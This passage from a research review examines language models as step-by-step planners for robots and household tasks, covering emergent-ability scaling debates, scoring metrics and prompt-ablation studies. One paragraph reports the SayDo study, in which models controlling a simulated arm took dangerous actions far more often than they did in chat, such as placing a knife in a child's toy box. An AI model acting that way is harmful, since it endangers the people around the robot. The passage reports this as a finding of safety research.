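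Wei, Wang and colleagues say they used six worked examples, but the prompt they print has seven. In one version, each example gave the instruction and then the plan. The other version added a short explanation between the two, for example that the user wants something to eat that isn't a fruit, so an energy bar will do. The table gives the percentage of correct plans in both studies.

| Model | Parameters, in billions | Ahn and colleagues, free writing | Wei, Wang and colleagues, plan only | Wei, Wang and colleagues, explanation first |
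|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 | 38 | 34.2 | 40.0 |
| PaLM | 62 | 72 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| PaLM | 540 | 74 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| LaMDA | 0.4 | n/a | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| LaMDA | 2 | n/a | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 | n/a | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| LaMDA | 68 | n/a | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 | n/a | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | n/a | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | n/a | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | n/a | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | n/a | 81.7 | 87.5 |
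| UL2 | 20 | n/a | 20.0 | 41.7 |
| FLAN | 137 | 43 | n/a | n/a |

PaLM's scores improve most at first and more slowly later, whereas an emergent ability should stay flat at first and then rise steeply. In the first study, nearly all the improvement comes between 8 and 62 billion parameters. In the second, the scores for plans alone rise by 32 points and then by 15. The studies used so few instructions that the gaps of 2 and 15 points between the two largest models could easily reflect the same underlying difference.

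LaMDA comes closest to showing a threshold. Its two smallest models score near the bottom, and the score rises by 20 points between 2 and 8 billion parameters. But the 8-billion model still fails on most instructions, and the later gains are gradual. GPT-3 appears to jump from 17.5% to 81.7%, but there is no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the rise was sudden. The largest GPT-3 model is also a later version than the other three, so its training may also differ.

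Larger models clearly do better within each of these families, but size predicts little about how models from different families compare. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beats LaMDA with 137 billion by more than 20 points and FLAN by 29. A threshold that depended only on parameter count would not produce this pattern.

The smallest PaLM model's mistakes are also hard to explain as an inability to break down instructions. In the free-writing test, it correctly planned 67% of the spelled-out instructions and 60% of those with reworded verbs, most of which need about four steps, but only 20% of the instructions that need a single skill. Perhaps it kept adding steps, such as delivering a can that the person had only asked it to pick up, because most of the worked examples had several. It also scored 20% on long tasks, well below the two larger models, but the middle model scored higher than the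 largest, at 73% to 60%.

The rest of the system can hide or compensate for many of a language model's weaknesses, as FLAN's results show. FLAN got none of the 15 long tasks right when it wrote freely, but 7 when it used the fixed list and the second score. Over all 101 instructions, the full system raised FLAN from 43% to 70%, while PaLM gained only 10 points. Ahn and colleagues conclude from comparing PaLM and FLAN that a better language model makes a better robot. That seems right, but the two models differ in training as well as size. No results are available for the smaller PaLM models with the full system, so it's unclear how much of their deficit would have remained.

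### The claim about chain of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues call chain-of-thought prompting an emergent ability of scale, with gains appearing only at around 100 billion parameters. Their claim is about whether a prompting method helps, not whether a model can plan at all, and it fits their arithmetic results much better than their robot results.

On the robot instructions, writing an explanation first doubled the scores of UL2 (20 billion parameters) and a smaller GPT-3 model (6.7 billion). It added 5 or 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter versions of PaLM and LaMDA, although differences that small could be chance. It lowered the score only for the two smallest GPT-3 models and made no difference for the two smallest LaMDA models. If there is a threshold for this task, it's far below 100 billion parameters.

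The explanation itself seems to have helped. When PaLM with 540 billion parameters explained its plan afterwards instead of beforehand, it scored 83.3%, only slightly above the 80.8% for plans alone. The wording mattered too. The main set of explanations gave 91.7%, but sets written by two other members of the team gave 88.3% and 85.0%, making the gain over plans alone about a third smaller with one set and three fifths smaller with the other.

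Wei, Wang and colleagues show two of the largest model's mistakes. Asked for a drink that is not Coke, the model chose a Sprite, which wasn't in the kitchen. Asked for something salty, it chose a lime soda. In both cases it put the steps in a sensible order but chose the wrong object.

### Robot planners in 2025 and 2026

SayCan could not easily react when a skill with a high score failed. Newer planners often write a complete plan, receive feedback and then revise it. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) measured in a simulator how much this helps. A robot arm had to put objects in a basket in an order that satisfied several rules, such as never placing the orange right before or after the lemon. In harder versions, some objects went on a plate, or the robot had to prepare a fruit salad for someone who dislikes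 sour fruit. These tasks put more constraints on the plan than most SayCan instructions do.

Each score in the table is the percentage of trials completed, out of 37 to 50 valid trials. The planner that revises its plan does so after every two actions or after a failure.

| Model | Coloured boxes | Household objects | Basket and plate | Fruit salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, one plan | 52 | 40 | 8 | 4 |
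| GPT-4.1-mini, revising | 82 | 89 | 18 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one plan | 14 | 54 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revising | 78 | 94 | 90 | 74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, one plan | 71 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, revising | 31 | 37 | 59 | 0 |

Revising helped in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the low scores have different causes. With the basket and plate, GPT-4.1-mini got every object to the right place in 92% of trials when it could revise, but it followed the ordering rules in only 18%. Llama had the opposite problem. Its single plans followed the rules 84% of the time for both boxes and household objects, where the rules differ only in the names. It completed 71% of the box tasks but only 10% of the household tasks because it chose bad coordinates for the household objects.

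The prompt still matters a great deal. When Wang, Karnik and colleagues asked for a revised plan without showing the model its previous plan and what had happened, Llama's score with the basket and plate fell from 59% to zero, and Gemini's score with household objects fell from 94% to 48%. The three models come from different companies, so we can't use the experiment to judge the effect of size.

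Scores also fall when models have to control movement more directly. In *EmbodiedBench* (2025), a set of 1,128 tasks, models did well on high-level household tasks but badly on low-level manipulation, where the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 28.9%. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), language models directed a real robot through tasks related to delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, and people scored 95%. According to the makers' post *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the people steered the robot from a computer through the same interface. The makers attribute the models' failures largely to poor spatial awareness, including movements that were much too large. A low score on such a test doesn't mean that a model broke the instruction into the wrong steps.

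A plan can also get a passing score without being complete. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) found that plans from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that passed a format check often lacked required steps.

For the newest models, the test most like SayCan is about safety. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models ordinary instructions that were dangerous to carry out because of something in the room. In one task, a person needs the cutting board and asks the robot to move the knife, but the only free space is a child's toy box. In separate runs, each model described what a robot should do, wrote a plan, and controlled a simulated arm by calling one skill at a time. It had the same information about the hazard each time.

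Across all the tasks, the share of runs with a dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 runs when they gave a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step. The overall increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% throughout and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. Alt did not set out to measure planning skill, but the results are a reason to be careful with tests that only ask for a written plan, because for some current models a sensible answer in text is poor evidence of which skills they will choose when they control the robot.

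## Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

In VirtualHome and in the robot kitchen, each plan passed or failed as a whole. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such scores can make an ability that improved steadily seem to appear suddenly. Their argument is only about how suddenly the ability appears. A large model that passes a test a small one fails can still do the task, even if ability rose steadily between the two.

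### How steady improvement turns into a leap

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. It is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Average loss over large amounts of text falls smoothly as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore assume, for illustration, that a model with N parameters has

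loss per token = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that a larger model has a lower loss. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability of getting one token right:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and counts only if all of them are right, as when a model adds two numbers and must get every digit of the sum. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

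chance of a perfect answer ≈ p^L

A researcher could instead count the mistakes:

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The second formula approximates the edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It falls linearly as p rises, while the first formula stays near zero until p is quite high.

The same arithmetic applies to a plan if we replace tokens with steps. The per-step success rate is the probability that a model gets one step right.

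| Per-step success rate | Expected correct steps, of 8 | Two-step plan fully right | Eight-step plan fully right | Chance of no fully right eight-step plan in 88 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.4% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 49% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 81% | 43% | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 7.9 | 98% | 92% | about 0 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds an average of 1.6 correct steps to an eight-step plan, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first improvement increases whole-plan success by about 5 points and the second by 37. The model seems to improve steadily in the two-step column, but someone who saw only the eight-step column might think it had suddenly learned to plan.

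The last column shows how a small test makes this worse. At a per-step rate of 0.5, a model gets one eight-step plan in 256 fully right. On a test of 88 tasks, the number Huang and colleagues used in VirtualHome, it would most likely score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a limit of resolution, since a test can't measure differences smaller than one divided by the number of items. For 88 tasks that is 1.1%, almost three times the model's true success rate. A test would need nearly 770 tasks to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. A score of zero would therefore suggest that the model can't do the task at all, although it gets half of the steps right.

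Schaeffer and colleagues also blame gaps between model sizes, like the one between the two largest GPT-3 models in the test on robot instructions.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-3 two kinds of arithmetic problem, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When answers had four or five digits and every digit had to be right, scores jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the jump disappeared. After they generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing metric. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

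This is their strongest evidence, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. But the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so four data points can't prove that improvement is smooth between those two sizes.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, from which Wei and colleagues took many of their examples. Wei had labelled cases as emergent on only 4 of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Exact match requires the whole answer to be identical to the reference. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

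Multiple-choice accuracy can produce a jump even when a task has only one step. If there are two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 49% to 51%, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

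The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two very common metrics would account for many of the cases anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, and that the other metrics mostly show no jump. They also point out that BIG-Bench combines at least 220 tasks with dozens of metrics and about ten model families. With so many curves, a few will probably jump by chance.

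"Goal step wikihow", the BIG-Bench task closest to instruction decomposition, is multiple-choice too. The jump on this task appeared in PaLM, but the rescoring covered only LaMDA, whose outputs were available. PaLM's jump might therefore still appear under a different metric.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire a new ability. Requiring several correct answers in a row produced a similar result in networks that classify handwritten characters. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump on its own, but not that it created any particular jump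 in a language model.

### What changes when the answer is a plan

The p^L formula holds only if mistakes are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true even of the tokens in an answer, and the steps of a plan are less independent still. Suppose a model understands half of its instructions and gets all eight steps right, but misunderstands the other half and gets all eight wrong. Its per-step rate is 0.5, so the formula predicts 0.4% success, but it succeeds on 50% of tasks. If another model always leaves out exactly one necessary step, its per-step rate is 0.875 and the formula predicts 34% success, but it never succeeds. The largest PaLM model's long robot plans sometimes failed in a similar way, by stopping after the first of two objects.

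The wikiHow results of Rahmani and colleagues allow a rough check. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters wrote a valid next step 64.1% of the time and a valid whole plan 11.2% of the time. If mistakes were independent, these two scores would fit plans of about five steps. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote a valid next step 67.4% of the time, so on the same assumption 14% of its whole plans should have been valid, but 55% were. The two tests don't judge steps in the same way, but the difference is too large for compounding mistakes alone to explain. Something else must have improved, such as the model's ability to keep a long answer coherent or follow the required format.

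The early VirtualHome and PaLM results also lack the long flat stretch that the argument is meant to explain. Their scoring was pass-or-fail, but even the smallest models got some plans accepted.

A smoother metric isn't always better. Many plans can carry out the same instruction, but edit distance compares a plan with only one of them. A plan for cleaning up a spill with a paper towel would lose points against a reference that uses a sponge, even if it worked. The overlap score in VirtualHome had the same problem. A metric like this may rise smoothly as models get larger because their plans become more like the reference, whether or not more of the plans work.

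However, a plan that lacks one necessary step fails. If the robot drives to the sponge and back without picking it up, it gets most of the steps right but doesn't clean up the spill. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei makes the same point about arithmetic, arguing that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore the right way to measure whether a model can be trusted with a task. To find out whether the ability grew gradually, researchers also need a partial-credit metric and a large enough test.

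### Replies to the argument

Wei and colleagues had already called the metric explanation incomplete in 2022. They objected that a jump in final answers doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance.

Applied to plans, this objection is that the formula explains why whole-plan success leaps when the per-step rate rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but not why the per-step rate rises. Schaeffer and colleagues would attribute that rise to the smooth fall in loss. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so its smooth fall doesn't guarantee that a model gets steadily better at, say, noticing that a cupboard is locked. The per-step rate could itself stay flat and then jump.

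Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. Loss improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance, which supports the metric explanation. But in the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve bent at the same model size where the scores jumped. In the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss among small models fell for the correct and incorrect options together, which didn't help the models choose between them. The two losses separated only at a larger size, where accuracy also rose.

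Wei and colleagues then tried several partial-credit metrics on three written tasks, and scores jumped on every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that partial credit isn't enough to make a metric smooth. They simulated a version of ROUGE, a partial-credit metric that rewards overlap with reference answers, and the score dropped sharply when they raised the error rate per token from 5% to 10%.

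In the blog post, Jason Wei adds that smooth curves on some tasks don't imply smooth curves on all of them. One example is turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself has a large kink. Wei also argues that the jumps don't come from plotting model size on a logarithmic scale, because the rise in GPT-3's arithmetic performance between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear scale.

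Wei's most useful argument is that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when the pass-or-fail score will rise. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Researchers can predict some results from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but they can't predict others even from models trained with half of it, so developers can't plan for those results, whatever we call them.

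### Attempts to predict the jump

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the pass-or-fail score but gave models more attempts. A model answers the same question until it has succeeded once or twice or has made 100,000 attempts, and its success rate is estimated by dividing successes by attempts. Small models that would normally score zero succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size.

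The researchers then used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would do. On a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model reached 5.990%. The same method overshot by 19% when the task was to name a film from a row of emojis. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guesses succeed too often. It would work well for plans that a program can check, since a simulator could run thousands of attempts.

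Hu and colleagues also use their results to correct part of the multi-step explanation. They model the success rate as

success rate ≈ exp(−cN^−a)

with positive c and a, which is the earlier formula for p in a slightly different notation. If every step improves at the same rate a, requiring eight correct steps instead of one only makes c larger. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the curve for the whole plan then has exactly the same shape as the curve for a single step, but it begins at a larger size. With a = 0.5, for example, a model would need 64 times as many parameters to match the single-step success rate on an eight-step plan. The all-or-nothing metric delays the rise without making it any steeper. A single step rises just as steeply, perhaps at sizes too small for anyone to have tested.

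Hu and colleagues prove that if some steps improve more slowly than others, growth slows relative to this formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall performance. Yet on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from worked examples, growth sped up, which having several steps can't explain. They suggest that a model may contain more than one mechanism for solving a task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. Their evidence is fairly weak: a formula based on two mechanisms fits the curves.

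**Loss thresholds.** *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) challenges Schaeffer and colleagues more directly. On 8 of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores rose only once the training loss fell below a threshold of about 2.2.

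Du and colleagues checked the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the answers. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75. The models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve, such as the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, can therefore include improvement that has nothing to do with the task.

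Researchers can't directly use loss to compare models trained on different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports that models trained on the same mix of text have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their size or architecture differs. Size then matters because it helps lower the loss, as does training on more text.

**Fine-tuning small models.** Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict a jump from models that still perform at chance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task. It makes the jump appear in weaker models, and more examples move it further. The method has three stages:

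1. Fine-tune copies of a small model, saved at different points in its training, on different amounts of data from the task.
2. Fit a curve that relates the amount of data to the loss at which scores start to rise.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain, which gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters to predict where models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. On exam questions and mathematical word problems, the predictions held for models trained with up to about four times as much computation, but on tests of common sense and grammar the limit was only about twice as much. Developers often increase computation by more than this from one generation to the next. The researchers also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine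 many skills. Planning for a robot also requires combining many skills.

They, too, found that jumps on two multiple-choice tests remained when they scored the probability of the correct answer.

Predictions of task scores remain unreliable even when researchers look beyond sudden jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The others included tasks on which scores jumped, fell, went up and down or showed no trend. Small changes to a test could change the pattern. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction as a challenge.

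### Variation between training runs

Researchers usually train one model of each size, because large models are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained about 200 small models of each size on addition, varying only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models trained on problems of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit problems. At many sizes they split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size.

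Someone who trains one model of each size would see a jump if one model happens to fail and the next size up succeeds. With other seeds, the same experiment gives a smooth curve. The jump is real for the individual model, which either has the skill or doesn't, but the size at which it occurs depends partly on chance. Models still split into those with the skill and those without it when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found that no model succeeded below a certain size, but most succeeded only at sizes well above it.

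To test something closer to a real language model, they reset the last layers of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies scored near zero and others at least 25%, the level of guessing. Copies of a model three times as large consistently scored about 25% or higher. Much of the gap arose because the copies near zero hadn't learned the format for answering multiple-choice questions.

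Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps inside models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply at a point in training that varied from run to run. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

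The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied these patterns from the version just after a jump into the version just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence of a sudden change inside the model that the choice of metric could not have created. But continuing a sequence is much simpler than planning, and these jumps occurred during training rather than from one model size to the next.

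The VirtualHome and robot planning experiments compared one trained model of each size, so some of the differences between sizes may come from this variation between training runs.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides accept that an all-or-nothing metric can hide steady progress, and Wei and colleagues published some of the evidence for this themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models. There is also good evidence that some jumps persist under continuous metrics, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

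Researchers still disagree about how many of the reported jumps are artefacts and what would count as evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a smooth curve under another metric as a reason to doubt a jump. Du and colleagues show that such a curve may measure something else. Jason Wei doubts that such a curve matters unless it helps predict the score people care about.

None of these studies tested whether a model can turn a short instruction into a plan. To settle the question for plans, researchers would need a family of models trained on the same text, with several training runs at each size, and a program that checks whether each plan reaches its goal. They would also need enough attempts per task to tell a success rate of one in a thousand from zero.

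## How much the examples in the prompt contribute

Unlike a change of metric, a change of prompt can alter a model's answers. In Ahn and colleagues' robot tests, a single worked example considerably improved PaLM's plans. The example may have supplied part of the plan, so that PaLM only had to copy the steps and change the objects. Or it may have shown PaLM what kind of answer the test would accept, which let it use an ability it already had.

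A high score on prompts with examples overstates how well a model can break down an instruction by itself if the examples mostly supply plans. The examples may instead mostly show the form of the answer, in which case a low score without them understates that ability.

### ReAct and the ALFWorld game

ReAct is a way of prompting a model to mix written reasoning with actions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested it mainly with the largest PaLM model. One test was a text game from *ALFWorld* (2020), in which a model does household tasks by typing commands such as "go to cabinet 1". After each command, the game describes what the character can now see, or prints "Nothing happens" if the command failed. The six types of task are putting one object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it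 somewhere.

A ReAct prompt contains two solved games of the same type as the test game, to which a person has added thoughts. One example task is to put a spray bottle on a toilet. The first thought divides the task into finding the bottle, taking it and putting it on the toilet, and the next lists places where the bottle might be. Thoughts don't change anything in the game, which prints only "OK" in response.

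Yao and colleagues wrote three such solutions for each task type and tried all six ordered pairs of them as prompts. With these ReAct prompts, PaLM solved 71% of 134 new games at best, 57% on average and 48% at worst. When they removed the thoughts from the same examples, the best score was 45%, and they noticed that the model often failed to divide the goal into smaller ones or lost track of what it had done. This looks like evidence that writing out its reasoning helps a model break down an instruction, but the choice of examples alone moved the ReAct score by 23 points, almost as much as the 26 points lost from the best score by removing the thoughts.

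### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested which parts of the prompt produced the success. They later published a longer version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025). PaLM was no longer available, so they used OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2023 and 2024.

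Some of their changes affected only the thoughts in the examples. They removed the thoughts, or moved them all to the start of the solution, with or without the names of particular objects and places. They also replaced thoughts with irrelevant text such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", reversed the order of the sentences, and added commands that fail, with or without an explanation of the failure.

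Other changes made the examples less like the test game. In one version, the examples used synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept the original names. In another, the objects went to different places and the solutions included pointless repeated actions. Other versions cut the solutions to the fewest possible steps, gave one example of each task type, or replaced one or both examples with games of a different type.

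The table gives the percentage of games each model completed, rounded to whole numbers. The GPT-4 columns are for the March and June 2023 versions.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 28 | 51 | 23 | 27 | 57 |
| No thoughts | 34 | 44 | n/a | 70 | 43 |
| All thoughts at the start | 47 | 62 | 43 | 40 | 50 |
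| At the start, names removed | 41 | 51 | 33 | 27 | 47 |
| Irrelevant text as thoughts | 30 | 41 | 37 | 37 | 30 |
| Sentences reversed | 28 | 43 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed commands added | 43 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53 |
| Failed commands explained | 42 | 45 | 37 | 37 | 30 |
| Synonyms in examples | 2 | 48 | 13 | 10 | 50 |
| Other places, pointless actions | 30 | 43 | 23 | 20 | 47 |
| Shortest solutions | 20 | 40 | 50 | 53 | 43 |
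| One example of each type | 32 | n/a | 23 | 23 | 50 |
| One example of another type | 28 | 18 | 17 | 20 | 60 |
| Both examples of another type | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, but GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 because of cost. With 60 games, a score near 50% could be off by about 13 points in either direction, so chance may explain many of the smaller differences.

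Mixing thoughts with actions did little for the OpenAI models, which all scored 11 to 20 points higher when the thoughts came at the start. The June version of GPT-4 did best with no thoughts, scoring 70% compared with 27% for the original prompt. Thoughts also often failed to lead to usable actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct's next command after a thought was invalid 40% of the time. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning matters little, but this is less convincing for Claude, whose score fell from 57% to 30% when irrelevant text replaced the thoughts.

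Changing the type of both examples had a much larger effect, and every model scored 7% or below. Bhambri and colleagues argue that the models were retrieving an approximate solution from the prompt rather than reasoning. When only one of the two examples was changed, most scores changed little, though GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 51% to 18%. The models that could fit six examples into their prompts also did about as well as before when only one was relevant, so they must have been able to use that example and ignore the other five.

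A later result helps explain why one example is so effective. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a simple script that solves all 134 games without a language model. The script searches for the object in the places where such objects most often appeared in the training games, then runs a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as take, heat and put down. An example of the right type therefore contains nearly the whole breakdown of the task, and the model only has to change the names and search the house.

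### The form of the answer

Using two mismatched examples changed both the sample plans and the commands shown in the prompt, so the collapse in performance doesn't establish that examples supply the plan. The original prompt goes straight from a one-line introduction to the examples, without listing the commands. If both examples are about putting objects down, the prompt never shows the command for heating. The model may then correctly identify heating an egg as a step but fail to produce the right command.

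When the examples used synonyms, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 28% to 2% and both versions of GPT-4 lost at least 10 points. These examples still contained the whole plan, so the drop is easier to explain by the changed wording than by missing steps. The models may have copied names that the game didn't recognise.

A strict command format can hide a model's ability completely. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it added justifications to its commands, which the game couldn't parse. They chose not to write a more permissive parser, so that all models faced the same conditions. In a different set-up, *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 78.4% of 134 ALFWorld games. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 because the game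 didn't recognise their commands. With other methods, Gemini solved at least 71% of the games in each of four task types.

These cases support the reply Wei, Wang and colleagues had made in their chain-of-thought paper, that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure with one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. But a higher score with another prompt isn't always better evidence that the model has it, because if the new prompt contains the steps, the model may only have shown that it can follow them.

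To find out whether the examples teach the model the form of the answer or supply steps of the plan, researchers would have to vary how similar the examples are to the test while holding the form fixed. They could list every command with its exact syntax, accept any output with a clear meaning, and compare scores when the prompt contains examples of the same type of task, a related type, an unrelated type, or no examples. If scores fell as the examples became less similar, the examples had been supplying steps, whereas if scores stayed level, they had mostly been teaching the form.

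Bhambri and colleagues came close to this in two smaller experiments with GPT-3.5 Instruct. When the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, the model's score fell from 52% to 9%, even though it only had to repeat commands it had already seen. When the examples showed how to heat an object and the task was only to put one somewhere, its score fell from 18% to zero. Missing commands can't easily explain either result, so this model seems to have depended on the examples for the sequence of steps.

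Fixing the form of the commands is difficult, even with an explicit list. The ALFWorld prompt printed in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) lists the commands separately from the examples. The list includes heating and cleaning but omits cooling, so a model would still have to learn the cooling command from an example or guess it.

### Examples of a method for stacking blocks

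Block-stacking puzzles make it easier to keep the form of the answer the same. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange blocks one at a time and a program checks the plan. In 261 of the paper's problems, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The prompts ranged from having no examples to demonstrating a method in detail. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

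| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| No examples, "let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General examples, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Examples that explain why each action is allowed | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Method for any block problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Method for building one stack | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

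GPT-4 gained almost nothing from examples that showed only what a plan looks like or examples that explained each action. Its score jumped to 51.3% when the examples demonstrated a method that solves any block problem by putting every block on the table and then rebuilding the stacks from the bottom. The format of the answer can't explain this jump. The examples supplied a procedure that GPT-4 had not been using successfully by itself.

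Stechly and colleagues conclude that such prompts help only when they are very specific to the problem. Their scores only partly support this, because the method for any block problem worked nearly as well as the narrower one for both GPT-4 models, and better for Claude. But even the broader method applies to only one kind of puzzle, and a person had to work it out and write it down.

Their results for taller stacks are stronger evidence that the models hadn't fully learned the method. The stacking examples had only two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the test stacks grew towards 20 blocks. Longer plans offer more chances for a mistake, so some decline was likely even if the models had learned the method. Stechly and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether such mistakes explained the whole decline. Five models correctly answered all 118 single-digit problems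 that could appear as steps in a longer calculation, yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell on long calculations. Simple arithmetic mistakes are therefore an unlikely cause, though finding the next operation in a long expression is harder than solving it in isolation.

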